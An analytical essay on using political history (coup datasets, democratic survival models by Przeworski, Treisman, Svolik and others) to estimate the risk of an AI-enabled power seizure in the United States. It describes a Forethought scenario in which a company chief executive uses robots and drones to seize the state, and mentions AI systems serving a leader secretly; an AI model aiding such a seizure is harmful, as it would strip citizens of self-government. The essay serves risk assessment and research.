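# Objections to using political history to estimate the risk of AI-enabled power seizure

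## The question, the historical data and the two objections

An AI-enabled power seizure is the use of advanced AI by one person or a small group, such as a president, a general or the head of an AI company, to take illegitimate control of a state. AI systems taking power for themselves are a separate concern with its own literature. Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled power seizure, so anyone estimating how likely one is must reason from similar events. Political scientists have catalogued the obvious candidates for decades: coups, elected leaders who made themselves autocrats, and democracies that gradually weakened. People disagree about whether we can learn much about AI from these records.

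In July 2025 the podcast host Gus Docker asked Tom Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup was over the next 30 years. Davidson is the lead author of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that works on AI strategy. Davidson estimated about 10% for the United States, calling it a guess, and would have said around 2% based on existing political trends alone, without AI (transcript of the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*).

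A sceptic could check the 2% estimate against the history of coups and takeovers. The other eight percentage points rest mostly on an argument about technology, which no historical record can confirm directly. Davidson expects AI capabilities to grow quickly, sees no appetite in the United States for regulating AI companies, and thinks the country is doing a poor job of constraining its president. The last reason concerns ordinary politics, so the two figures are harder to separate than they look. Even so, a methodical forecaster would start as Davidson did, with the risk without AI, and would compare it with the historical record.

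### Coups, takeovers and backsliding

The most widely used definition of a coup comes from Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other elites within the state to remove the sitting executive. The attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The men who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 held power for only three days, so their attempt counts as a failure.

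A coup can succeed with very few troops. Forethought cites the 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin), in which sixty troops deposed President Christophe Soglo. A force that small cannot defeat an army, so it depends on many other soldiers standing aside. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview from August 2025, Davidson explains why they often do, drawing on *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers do not want to fight their own side, so each tries to back whoever is going to win. The plotters' main task is therefore to make everyone believe that the coup has already succeeded, which is why they try to seize the radio station. They announce that the senior generals support them, and if nobody contradicts the broadcast, officers who dislike the new regime fall in line because they think everyone else has.

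In an incumbent takeover, the person seizing power already holds office. An elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and moves powers into the executive, and democracy ends when the leader removes the last effective check. This is also called an executive coup, a self-coup or, in Spanish, an *autogolpe*. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century. By 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, though nobody can give the exact day it changed.

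Democratic backsliding is the broader term, covering any decline in democratic quality led by those in office, whether or not democracy eventually breaks down. Hungary after 2010 is the standard example. Elections continued, but the government bought off or threatened media outlets and removed checks on its own power one at a time, and no single step looked like the end of democracy.

These differences affect how events are counted. A coup has a date, but for takeovers and backsliding a researcher has to decide when a country crossed the threshold, and reasonable researchers decide differently.

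### From a yearly hazard to a thirty-year risk

To estimate a probability from history, a forecaster needs a reference class, the set of past cases to which the new case supposedly belongs. The base rate is how often the event occurred in that class. For democracies, the base rate is most useful when expressed as a hazard, which is the probability that a democracy breaks down in a given year if it has survived until then.

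Suppose the hazard is h and stays the same every year. The democracy survives one year with probability 1 − h, and survives t years in a row with probability (1 − h)^t. The probability that it breaks down at some point within t years is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − h)^t

If the hazard is 0.5% a year, the chance that a democracy survives 30 years is 0.995^30, or about 86%, so the risk of breakdown is about 14%. (Multiplying 0.5% by 30 gives 15%, which is slightly too high because it counts democracies that have already broken down as still at risk.) The same risk sounds negligible as an annual figure but not as a 30-year one, and a good deal of the disagreement about whether a risk is "tiny" comes from people quoting different periods.

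The formula can also convert a probability over 30 years into a yearly hazard. Davidson's 2% corresponds to roughly 0.07% a year, or one in 1,500, and the 10% to about 0.35%, or one in 285. On these guesses, AI raises the average yearly risk about fivefold.

That figure is an average, and few people who worry about AI think the hazard will stay flat. If it varies, the forecaster multiplies the survival chances of the individual years instead of raising a single year's chance to a power. For example, if sufficiently capable AI arrives only after ten years and the risk stays at its background level until then, the annual hazard in the remaining twenty years has to be about 0.5%, about seven times the background, for the total risk to reach 10%. Davidson did not say how the risk was spread over the 30 years, so the single figure is compatible with many paths.

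The simplest way to estimate h is to divide the number of events by the number of country-years in which they could have happened. Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. If we assume roughly 150 countries existed throughout, those 61 years contain 9,150 country-years, so the rate of successful coups is about 2.5% per country per year. At that rate, a country has a more than 50% chance of at least one successful coup over 30 years.

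This figure is implausibly high for the United States. Only 2.6% of the attempts took place in Europe, and coups have been rare in stable democracies everywhere. If the forecaster narrows the reference class to countries more like the United States, the estimate drops steeply, but how far depends on which similarities the forecaster considers important.

### What the datasets count

Powell and Thyne built their coup dataset from 14 earlier lists, which yielded 2,141 possible events, and rejected more than 800 of them. They could not verify some of these, and others turned out to be rebel offensives or popular protests. Many were plots and rumours, which they exclude on principle because governments often invent plots to justify repression.

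Two of their exclusions matter a great deal for AI. One is the 52 self-coups, which they dropped because a sitting leader who grabs extra power is not trying to unseat the executive. That is sensible for a study of coups, but a forecaster who relies on coup data alone leaves out incumbent takeovers, which Davidson regards as the greater danger in established democracies even without AI.

They also require the perpetrators to come from within the state. Foreign armies and mercenaries do not qualify, and neither would a company. Companies have played a part in coups before: in AXRP Davidson mentions the "banana republic" case, in which an American fruit company arranged for a military coup in a poor country. Yet Powell and Thyne count a foreign-backed coup only if locals carried it out, as they do with Iran in 1953, where the CIA helped but Iranians overthrew Mosaddeq. By the same rule a coup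 that a fruit company paid for would enter the data as the work of local officers, and the company would leave no trace. The absence of corporate coups from this dataset is therefore partly a product of its definition. It would be a mistake to read it as sixty years of evidence that companies do not attempt them. (They do seem to be rare all the same. Asked whether an arms manufacturer had ever used its own weapons to stage a coup, Davidson knew of none.)

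The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never led to an attempt. It also records what type of actor started each one. The updated version of Powell and Thyne's list has only 245 successful coups from 1950 to 2024, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of coups and self-coups. The Cline Center covers a few more years, but too few to explain a total almost twice as high, so most of the gap must come from what each team counts as a coup. A forecaster's base rate can therefore nearly double depending on which list they use.

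Other datasets track regimes instead of events. Some classify every country in every year as a democracy or a non-democracy, and record the years in which a democracy broke down, whether because of soldiers, an elected president or an invading army. These datasets are the natural source for estimating a hazard rate, the probability that a democracy breaks down in a given year, and they include breakdowns like Venezuela's, which coup lists miss. But they omit anything short of breakdown, and rich democracies have had very few breakdowns.

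Expert ratings cover some of what lies between. The best-known ratings come from the Varieties of Democracy project at the University of Gothenburg. The project asks country specialists to rate elections, courts, press freedom and much else, and combines their answers into scores from 0 to 1. A decline like Hungary's shows up in these scores long before any final collapse. But the forecaster has to trust the raters' judgment and decide how large a fall in the score counts as an event.

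All of these sources describe the institutions of states. If a private company became powerful enough to dictate to a government while elections, courts and newspapers carried on as before, the scores might barely change.

### An AI scenario and the two objections

In one scenario in Forethought's report, a company's AI systems take over developing better AI, and progress accelerates. Soon they can do most other mental work, then physical work, and the company replaces its employees with them. It brings in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment, which it spends on factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break the company up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials. He then declares himself acting head of state while thousands more drones patrol the capital.

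Forethought offers this scenario as an illustration, and its other scenarios feature presidents and military officers. Still, this one shows how badly an AI-enabled seizure of power can fit the historical categories. Powell and Thyne's rules would exclude it because the usurper holds no public office. The usurper also doesn't need to persuade soldiers or seize the radio station.

Coups and takeovers have happened at a certain rate in a certain class of countries. The argument is that an AI-enabled seizure in the United States would be another event of that kind, so its probability should be somewhere near that rate. Two objections to this argument would shift the estimate in opposite directions.

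The first objection is that the historical record understates the risk because it contains nothing like advanced AI. Its main proponent is Forethought. Everyone who seized or kept power in the past needed the cooperation of other people, who could refuse. AI that fully replaces soldiers and officials would remove that need. Forethought's report adds that leaders could have AI systems that obey them openly or serve them secretly, or capabilities that nobody else has. How often people seized power when they needed others to cooperate is therefore a poor guide to how often it would happen when they don't.

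The second objection is that the historical record overstates the risk, at least for a country like the United States. Most coups took place in poor or unstable states, and rich, long-established democracies almost never fall, so on this view fears of an AI coup in one of them are implausible. The factual premise comes from political scientists who study the survival of democracies, most famously Adam Przeworski, although their work is not about AI. Even people who are alarmed about AI tend to accept the premise. *Extreme power concentration*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that ranks the issue among the world's most pressing, says that "there are almost never coups in mature democracies". The arguments it lists against working on the problem include the possibility that power will stay distributed by default.

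Both objections deny that the forecaster can apply the general rate of coups to the United States and AI, but they disagree about whether doing so overstates or understates the risk. Both could be largely right, since the risk in rich democracies may have been close to zero until now, and AI may be about to change that. Davidson takes a similar position in AXRP. Leaving AI aside, he describes mature democracies as pretty robust to military coups but, on recent evidence, less robust to executive ones. He and a sceptic would have to argue about why the rich democracies lasted. If wealth and old institutions protected them by making soldiers and officials unwilling to help a usurper, AI could weaken that protection by reducing the usurper's need for their help.

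## The argument that durable democracies make an AI coup implausible

It helps to set out the sceptic's case step by step, because people who accept one step often reject the next. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. Rich democracies with a long democratic history almost never break down.
2. Outside China, the countries that lead in AI are rich, old democracies, above all the United States.
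3. An AI-enabled power seizure would be one more attempt of a kind that these democracies have always resisted.
4. So the prior probability that one succeeds is very low, and only strong evidence should raise it.

A prior probability here is what a forecaster believes before looking at evidence about AI. Political scientists have spent decades testing the claim that rich, old democracies last, and it holds up well. But their research covered generals and presidents, so anyone drawing a conclusion about AI has to add the next two steps and defend them separately.

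### Income and survival

In 1959 the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued that richer countries are more likely to sustain democracy. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, distinguished two processes that could link wealth and democracy. Growth might turn dictatorships into democracies, or democracies might appear at any income level, for various reasons, but collapse in poor countries and survive in rich ones. To test these explanations, they classified the regimes of 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 as democracies or dictatorships, left out six countries that depended mainly on oil, and counted how often each kind of regime ended at each level of income.

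They found little sign that growth brings dictatorships down, but income made a large difference to whether democracies lasted. A democracy with an income per head below $1,000 (in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries) had a 12.5% chance of collapsing in any given year, which implies an expected life of eight years. Between $1,001 and $2,000, the yearly chance was 5.7%. The highest income at which any democracy fell was $6,055, in Argentina in 1975. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level and none collapsed, while 39 of the 69 poorer ones did. Democracies above $7,000 went through a combined 107 years without growth, and all of them survived. The United States had an income of about $18,000 in 1990, three times Argentina's in 1975.

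Przeworski and Limongi thought the threshold held before 1950 too, though they admitted their income figures for those years were rough extrapolations. They put Germany's income in 1933 at $1,474 and Italy's in 1922 at $1,814. If these estimates are roughly right, the two most famous democratic collapses happened in countries about as poor as the ones where democracy kept failing after the Second World War.

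Democracies above this threshold have since broken down. Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, name Turkey as the glaring exception and also mention the Maldives. Turkey stopped meeting the minimum standard for an electoral democracy between 2016 and 2018, when it was about 70% richer than Argentina had been in 1975. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, lists further cases, including Malaysia in 2014 and Hungary in 2018, although the datasets disagree about which of these were breakdowns. Hungary's income was about $26,000 (in more recent dollars, so not comparable with the $6,055). Leaving aside foreign occupations and a disputed rating of the United States, Treisman found no breakdown at a higher income, and none in a democracy more than 52 years old.

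In Turkey and Hungary, elected leaders undermined democracy. Brownlee and Miao found that democracies above the Argentine line still looked safe from military coups, with Thailand in 2014 a near miss. The sceptic's first step is therefore much stronger for coups than for incumbent takeovers.

### A yearly hazard for the United States

Treisman, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, went on to estimate the hazard for individual countries. (He published a revised version in 2023 as *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*; the figures here come from the 2021 draft.) He used a survival model, in which the hazard for a democracy of age t is

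h(t) = λ p t^(p−1) × exp(βx)

The first part is a baseline hazard, which falls as a democracy ages if p is below 1. The second part scales it up or down according to the country's characteristics, x, such as its income, growth, past breakdowns and neighbours. Polity is a project that scores regimes from −10 to +10 and counts 6 or more as a democracy. In its data, doubling a country's income cuts the hazard by about a third, and each earlier breakdown multiplies it by more than four.

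Treisman repeated the exercise with V-Dem, Freedom House and the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy. Freedom House, an American organisation, rates countries "free", "partly free" or "not free". The Lexical Index records whether a country holds competitive elections in which practically all adults can vote. The first column of numbers below gives his hazards for the United States, using the latest data he had. The other two columns follow arithmetically from the first if the hazard stays constant.

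| Event in the United States | Yearly hazard | Risk over 30 years | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls below Polity's threshold | 0.04% | 1.2% | about 9 |
| Stops being a democracy (V-Dem) | 0.07% | 2.1% | about 5 |
| Loses "free" status (Freedom House) | 0.6% | 16.5% | already above 10% |
| Stops being an electoral democracy (Lexical Index) | 0.00002% | 0.0006% | about 18,500 |

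The last column quantifies "strong evidence" as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. A forecaster multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. Someone who starts from the V-Dem figure needs evidence about AI with a ratio of only five to reach Davidson's 10%, while someone who starts from the Lexical Index needs evidence thousands of times stronger. This range is very wide for a single country and a single author, but part of it arises because the estimates cover different events. A country can slip to "partly free" without becoming a dictatorship. Davidson's guess for the risk without AI is 2%, almost exactly the V-Dem figure, so he and the sceptic may not disagree about ordinary politics.

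Treisman warns against relying too much on the exact numbers and puts more weight on comparisons. He estimates from the Polity data that Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to lose its democracy than the United States in 2018, and Chile in 1972 was 234 times more likely. When he dropped the variables that had no significant effect, the multiples fell to 62 and 154. The American economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year to raise the country's risk to Chile's, which was only 11%. Of the democracies that failed, Greece in 1949 had the lowest estimated risk, about five times that of the United States.

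He also tested his models' forecasts by ranking countries by risk using data up to 2017 and comparing the ranking with what happened in 2019 and 2020. All four countries that V-Dem recorded as ceasing to be liberal democracies were among the twenty he had ranked as most at risk. A simpler model, fitted to data up to 1999, predicted 22 Polity breakdowns between 2000 and 2018, exactly the number that occurred. For V-Dem it predicted 19, and there were 40. These results are good evidence that he can identify fragile democracies, but much weaker evidence about whether the hazard for a very safe one is 0.04% or 0.4%.

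Two democracy ratings have since downgraded the United States. Polity reclassified it as a non-democracy in early 2025, according to Forking Paths' *Is American democracy doomed?* Treisman had already objected to a similar rating for 2020, which he thought broke Polity's own rules. According to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* no longer classes the country as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years, but still classes it as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections. If Polity rather than V-Dem is right, a breakdown with an estimated chance of 1 in 2,500 a year happened within about seven years of the estimate.

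By February 2025, Przeworski himself had stopped relying on his statistical model, though he did not say it was wrong. He had earlier written that an outright collapse of democracy at American income levels was "out of the realm of the imaginable", a line that Democracy Paradox's *Adam Przeworski* (2020) quotes from his book on democratic crises. In a diary entry that month, Przeworski (2025) applied the model to the United States again and got a probability of one in 1.8 million country-years. He admitted that neither this result nor his theoretical work equipped him to understand what was going on around him.

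### The debate over *Why Democracies Survive*

Brownlee and Miao wrote their article to reassure people. They used 235 spells of democracy between 1920 and 2019, covering 5,563 country-years, to estimate how the yearly chance of breakdown varied with income from sources other than oil and minerals. For an average electoral democracy of the early twenty-first century, the chance of surviving 20 years is a little over one in three at an income of $1,000, 60% at $5,000, 75% at $10,000 and 97% at $20,000. Even the 97% figure implies a risk of breakdown of about 0.15% a year, or 4.5% over 30 years. That is higher than Treisman's Polity and V-Dem estimates for the United States, as expected, since the United States has a far higher income and perhaps a much longer democratic history.

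They also counted 30 countries that had a substantial period of backsliding between 2000 and 2019, and democracy survived in 22 of them. Of the 28 breakdowns, 20 came without any such period beforehand. Since 2000, executive takeovers had become more common and military coups less common, and the two trends roughly offset each other.

The *Journal of Democracy* published several replies alongside the article. In *The Danger is Real*, Mounk (2022) accepted that affluence predicts stability but objected to counting Hungary, Poland and the United States as survivors while the struggle there was still going on. In his view, Brownlee and Miao had assumed the survival they set out to prove. In *The Value of “Tyrannophobia”*, Ginsburg thought their line between backsliding and breakdown was too blurred for their argument to rely on it so heavily. He added that alarm about tyranny may help keep democracies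 alive. If so, citing their record of survival to reassure people could weaken one of the causes of that record.

The criticism that matters most for AI comes from Bermeo (2022), who pointed out in *Questioning Backsliding* that income per head is only a stand-in for the social relations that restrain would-be autocrats. De-industrialisation and the concentration of wealth may be changing those relations even while income keeps rising. Bermeo also cited research by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, who separated a country's ability to avoid backsliding from its ability to survive it. They found that wealth helps a country avoid backsliding but doesn't affect whether its democracy survives once backsliding has begun. If they are right, wealth is a poor reason for confidence about a country that is already backsliding. They also estimated that 23% of backsliding democracies survive, compared with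 Brownlee and Miao's 71%, because the two teams use different definitions and measures.

In their rejoinder, *A Quiet Consensus* (2022), Brownlee and Miao observed that their critics generally agreed with them that wealthy democracies endure. That is fair with regard to outright breakdown, but the disputed cases have not become much clearer since. Kaufman (2025) counts Hungary among the countries where democracy "collapsed entirely". Yet by May 2026 NPR (2026) was calling Viktor Orbán Hungary's "then-Prime Minister", which is closer to the ordinary political ending Brownlee and Miao expected for him.

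### What might be doing the protecting

A forecaster can use a correlation without understanding it, as long as whatever produces it continues. Treisman says that he is forecasting from past patterns and that the process that produced them may change. The main worry with AI is that it may change this process, so the explanations for the pattern matter more here than in ordinary forecasting.

Przeworski and Limongi suggest that wealth makes dictatorship less worth fighting for. Suppose two sides can share the national income Y equally under democracy, or fight, with the winner taking everything. Winning rather than sharing is worth U(Y) − U(Y/2), where U is the satisfaction a side gets from its income. This prize shrinks as the country gets richer if doubling someone's income more than halves the value of an extra dollar. (If U is the logarithm of income, the prize is the same in rich and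 poor countries.) Fighting also destroys factories and equipment, and rich countries take longer to make up the loss. This argument assumes that the contenders want income and that taking power means a destructive fight. National wealth would not deter a chief executive who wanted power for its own sake and could take it with little damage.

Levitsky and Way (2024), in *The Resilience of Democracy’s Third Wave*, emphasise independent centres of power. They argue that capitalist development spreads money and influence among many people outside the state, leaving too many for a leader who wants total control to subdue. They report that, of the 53 high-income countries that do not depend on oil, Freedom House rated all but Hungary and Singapore as free in 2022. They exclude oil states because oil can make a country rich without spreading resources widely. An economy in which most income went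 to a few AI companies might have to be excluded for the same reason.

They also argue that competition in poorer democracies often survives because would-be autocrats are weak. Ukraine's president Viktor Yanukovych fell in 2014 when his security forces abandoned him and refused to put down the protests. AI that could do the work of those forces would not have abandoned him.

Habit may also matter. Once a governing party has lost an election, handed over power and come to no harm, the next handover is less frightening. LSE EUROPP's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014) describes the first change of party as the hard one. In Przeworski's model, the United States has had 23 such changes in the presidency. Brownlee and Miao make a related argument that party competition forces an elected leader who wants to rule indefinitely to defeat both rival parties and former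 supporters who balk at going that far. They add the condition that large-scale state repression is not an option.

Treisman's evidence on armies comes from re-examining a study of Latin America by Scott Mainwaring and Aníbal Pérez-Liñán, who had linked democratic breakdowns to political elites with little commitment to democracy. He found that the result depended on Argentina and Uruguay. Before each of the five breakdowns there, the military had radical aims and a preference for dictatorship, and in four of the five it carried out a coup. Western armies have stayed out of politics, and Treisman says there would be reason to worry if that changed. He found no comparable role for public opinion. In liberal democracies, falling popular support for democracy had practically no effect on later democratic quality.

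None of these studies has shown how much of the protection comes from each source. If wealth protects democracies mainly by making people unwilling to attempt a coup, AI matters to the extent that it makes an attempt easier, less risky or more rewarding, even if a usurper still needs as many helpers as before.

Levitsky and Way have themselves become less confident about the United States. In October 2026, according to the Journal of Democracy (2026), they argued that it had slid into competitive authoritarianism, a system in which elections are real but the governing party tilts them in its favour. They called the slide modest and reversible. The slide shows that independent centres of power can fail to prevent a good deal of damage, though it does not refute their account of why rich democracies survive.

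### Countries outside the argument

The survival record of democracies has no bearing on an AI-enabled seizure of power in China, which has never been a democracy, as Treisman remarks when discussing repression under Xi Jinping. Przeworski and Limongi's figures for dictatorships do not help either, because they treat successive dictatorships as one unbroken spell, even when ayatollahs replace a shah. Their data would therefore not record a faction's use of AI to take over an autocracy as an event.

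The argument also does not cover poorer or younger democracies. A president could misuse AI even in a country that does not lead in developing it, since governments can buy or copy systems developed elsewhere. On Brownlee and Miao's figures, a democracy with an income of $5,000 has a 40% chance of breaking down within 20 years, before accounting for any effect of AI. The sceptic can reply that the most dangerous systems will stay for a while with the leading companies, which outside China are mostly American. That may well be true, but it limits the sceptic's conclusion to a few countries for a limited time, and gives no reason to think that an AI-enabled power seizure somewhere in the world is unlikely.

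### Whether AI is one more attempt

The survival data can't show that rich democracies have "always resisted" such attempts, because they record breakdowns and leave out failed attempts. A yearly hazard is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. Treisman's 0.04% could mean a serious attempt every 25 years with a 1% chance of success, or one every 1,250 years with a 50% chance. The institutions would be extremely strong in the first case but almost untested in the second, where a technology that led more people to try would be very dangerous even if it didn't improve their odds.

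The argument is also circular. The sceptic concludes that AI does not change much by assuming that an AI-enabled seizure belongs in the same class as past coups and takeovers, which is the point Forethought disputes.

The sceptic can point out that Brownlee and Miao's data cover a century in which radio, television, computers and the internet gave rulers new ways to watch and persuade people, and that wealth kept predicting democratic survival throughout. People who say that this time is different have often been wrong, and it seems reasonable to ask them for evidence beyond a scenario. But usurpers still needed other people's help after each of those inventions, and Forethought argues that AI could remove that need.

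A forecaster who is unsure whether Forethought is right can't rely on the low prior alone. Suppose, for illustration, that she is 90% confident the old protections will hold, and uses the Polity figure of 1.2% over 30 years in that case. She sees a 10% chance that AI removes them, and puts the risk of a seizure at 30% if it does. Her estimate is then 0.9 × 1.2% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 4%, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the possibility she thinks unlikely. Halving the Polity figure would lower her estimate by only about half a percentage point.

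## Whether the survival record is distorted by survivorship and endogeneity

The sceptic's prior is low because rich, old democracies have a good survival record. Critics of such records make three complaints, which people often confuse. First, if scholars call a democracy "consolidated" because it has lasted, its survival can't confirm that consolidated democracies last. Second, the democracies that look durable today may have been safe from the start, in which case age did not make them safer. Third, some older feature of a country may have made it both rich and democratic, without its wealth protecting its democracy.

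### Calling survivors consolidated

In the mid-1990s Richard Gunther, P. Nikiforos Diamandouros and Hans-Jürgen Puhle published a study of how democracy took hold in southern Europe. They counted a democracy as sufficiently consolidated if it could survive a serious challenge, such as a major economic crisis or an outbreak of terrorism. The political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell objected in *Illusions and Conceptual Flaws* that they had treated survival as both part of the definition of consolidation and a consequence of it.

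Under Juan Linz's simpler definition, democracy is consolidated when it is "the only game in town" and no major political group sees another way to gain power. O'Donnell (1996), in *Another Institutionalization*, granted that this definition had advantages but saw little point in calling something "consolidated" when it will probably, though not certainly, endure.

Some definitions avoid this circularity. In *Toward Consolidated Democracies*, Linz and Alfred Stepan set minimal conditions that an observer can check while the democracy still exists, such as whether there is a working state and whether the transition from the old regime is complete. Other scholars look for a certain age, or for a peaceful handover between parties. But a democracy can have markers like these and still break down. *Dilemmas of Democratic Consolidation* (Ulfelder 2010) points out that the democracy the Thai army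 overthrew in 2006 had lasted fifteen years and had passed power peacefully from one party to another. It was also one of the richest democracies ever to break down, and its economy had been growing well.

The sceptic can avoid this complaint by not using the word "consolidated". Przeworski and Limongi sorted democracies by income, and Treisman's hazards depend on things like age and growth. A researcher can measure all of these without knowing whether the democracy later fell. The complaint applies only to someone who claims that consolidated democracies never fall and then, when one does, says it was never consolidated.

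### How a group grows safer while its members stay the same

Imagine a group of new democracies. Half are fragile, with a 5% chance of breaking down each year, and half are sturdy, with a 0.5% chance. No country ever changes. In the first year the average hazard is 2.75%, but the fragile democracies fall faster, so the sturdy ones make up more and more of those still standing. After t years, 0.95^t of the fragile ones and 0.995^t of the sturdy ones remain, and the average hazard among the survivors is

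(5% × 0.95^t + 0.5% × 0.995^t) / (0.95^t + 0.995^t)

| Years since the start | Share of survivors that are fragile | Average hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.75% |
| 20 | 28% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.5% |

After 50 years the average hazard has fallen by two thirds, even though no country in this group has consolidated. About one survivor in eleven is still fragile, and its chance of breaking down in the next year is still 5%. A researcher who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that habits of peaceful government strengthen with age.

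Among real democracies, the weak ones may drop out while the rest grow stronger. Either process lowers the average risk of breakdown, so a researcher can't tell from the decline alone how much each contributes. Political scientist Milan Svolik has built two statistical models of consolidation, one to sort democracies into those at risk and those not at risk, and one to look for a change as they age.

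### Svolik's two models

Svolik (2008), in *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, set out to distinguish democracies that survive because they are consolidated from those that survive because circumstances happen to favour them. The method has relatives in medicine and criminology, where researchers have to allow for patients who never relapse and former prisoners who never reoffend. Let π be the probability that a democracy is consolidated, which here means that it runs no risk of a return to authoritarian rule. The others do run a risk, and S(t) is the chance that one of them lasts t years. The share of all democracies still standing after t years is then

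π + (1 − π) × S(t)

As the years pass, S(t) shrinks towards zero and the expression levels off at π. Researchers can use that level to estimate how many democracies are consolidated, even though nobody can observe consolidation directly. The model also lets a country's characteristics affect π and S(t) separately. For example, wealth might make a democracy more likely to consolidate, or it might only delay the fall of one that hasn't.

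Svolik found that economic development, the type of executive and the kind of authoritarian regime that preceded a democracy all affect whether it consolidates. None of these affected how long an unconsolidated democracy lasted, which depended only on whether it went through a recession. He also concluded that many existing democracies are consolidated, and that earlier studies had greatly underestimated the risk of early breakdowns while overestimating the risk of late ones. The lower risk of late breakdowns favours the sceptic for a country as old as the United States.

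A forecaster can use the model to estimate the probability that a particular democracy is consolidated. Suppose half of all democracies are consolidated and the rest have a 5% chance of breaking down each year. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a democracy still standing after 50 years is consolidated is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95^50), or about 93%.

But if that democracy then fell, the model would have to treat it as one of the lucky 7%, because the model defines a consolidated democracy as one that cannot fall. This is O'Donnell's circle in statistical form. It does little harm when a researcher is estimating probabilities from past cases, but it matters for thinking about AI because the model cannot represent a democracy that was safe for a century and then stopped being safe.

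The other model allows the risk to change. Svolik (2014), in *Which Democracies Will Last?*, a journal article that came out in print in 2015, defines consolidation as a large, durable and statistically significant fall in the risk of breakdown at a well-defined point in a democracy's life. Leaving out the characteristics of individual countries, a change-point model of this kind works as follows:

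1. For every age, count how many democracies reached it and how many broke down at it.
2. Pick a candidate age, say 20 years, and estimate one yearly risk for younger democracies and another for older ones.
3. Calculate how probable the observed breakdowns would be if those two risks were correct.
4. Do the same for every other candidate age, and give more weight to the ages that fit the data better.
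5. Check whether a model with a change fits convincingly better than one in which the risk stays the same throughout.

In *The hunt for stable democracy* (2014), a summary for general readers, Svolik counts 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Military coups caused 55, and 27 followed a takeover by the incumbent executive. Of the other eight, six happened during civil wars and two during popular uprisings.

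The risk of a coup drops after a democracy has survived for about two decades, from 1 in 33 a year to 1 in 200. If those risks stayed constant, they would amount to about 60% and 14% over 30 years. For incumbent takeovers Svolik found no such decline. He compares coups to a childhood disease whose danger disappears if the patient lives long enough, although 14% over 30 years is rather high for a danger that has disappeared. (The estimate isn't specific to rich countries, which helps explain why it is so far above Treisman's hazards for the United States.)

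Sorting alone could produce a drop like this. Suppose half of a group of democracies have a 10% chance of breaking down each year and half have a 0.1% chance, and again no country's risk changes over time. The group's breakdown rate would be about 3.1% a year over the first 20 years and 0.3% over the next 60, a bigger fall than Svolik found. Researchers can reduce the problem by controlling for income and other characteristics, but only to the extent that those measures capture what makes a country fragile.

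Sorting explains the result for takeovers less well. If some democracies were much more prone to takeovers than others, the prone ones would tend to fall early and the average risk of takeover would decline too. Democracies may differ less in their exposure to takeovers than in their exposure to coups. Or the risk may in fact decline, and 27 cases may be too few to show it.

### Presidents, generals and the value of age

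The long history of democracy in the United States is a reasonable ground for doubting that a military coup will happen, but Svolik's evidence suggests it is a poor ground for doubting that a president could use AI to escape the courts and the legislature. Takeovers by incumbents also make up a growing share of democratic breakdowns.

Treisman's model uses one hazard for all breakdowns. If age protects democracies only against coups, the model will overstate how well an old democracy is protected against its own leaders.

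The sceptic can still point to wealth, because Svolik found both kinds of breakdown more likely in poorer and stagnating economies. Takeovers also tended to occur in new democracies that were rich in natural resources or had a presidential constitution. The United States has a presidential constitution but is not a new democracy.

Svolik explains the contrast by the strength of the government. Democracies fall to coups when the government is too weak to withstand organised violence, and to takeovers when the leader has gathered enough power to undermine the institutions from within. AI systems that obeyed only the head of state could therefore lower the risk of a coup, by making the government harder for officers to overthrow, while raising the risk of a takeover, by making the leader harder for anyone else to restrain. A forecaster who estimates one combined risk would miss these opposite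 changes.

Svolik's finding that coup risk falls with age comes from cases in which armed or security forces removed a government. There is no obvious reason for it to apply to an AI company with its own robots.

### Whether wealth does the protecting

Wealth is the sceptic's other support, and economists have attacked it directly. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, accepted that richer countries are more democratic. They asked whether a country becomes more democratic as it becomes richer. Leaving out the error term and some further controls, their equation is

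d(i,t) = α × d(i,t−1) + γ × y(i,t−1) + μ(t) + δ(i)

Here d(i,t) is the democracy score of country i in period t, and y is the logarithm of its income per head. The term μ(t) captures worldwide trends, and δ(i) is a constant for each country that accounts for its fixed characteristics, such as its geography or colonial past. Without this constant, income predicts democracy (γ is positive). When the four economists included it, the relationship disappeared in the data for 1960 to 2000. They suggested that events at critical moments, often centuries ago, had set some countries on a path to both wealth and democracy and others on a path to neither.

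A democracy score combines how democracies arise with whether they last. In *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* (2009), the same four economists examined transitions in each direction. With the country constants included, income no longer predicted the arrival of democracy or its breakdown. On this account, the Argentine line that Przeworski and Limongi drew may correctly identify the safe countries even though income isn't what makes them safe. Instability could also lower income, since investors have good reason to avoid a country with frequent coups.

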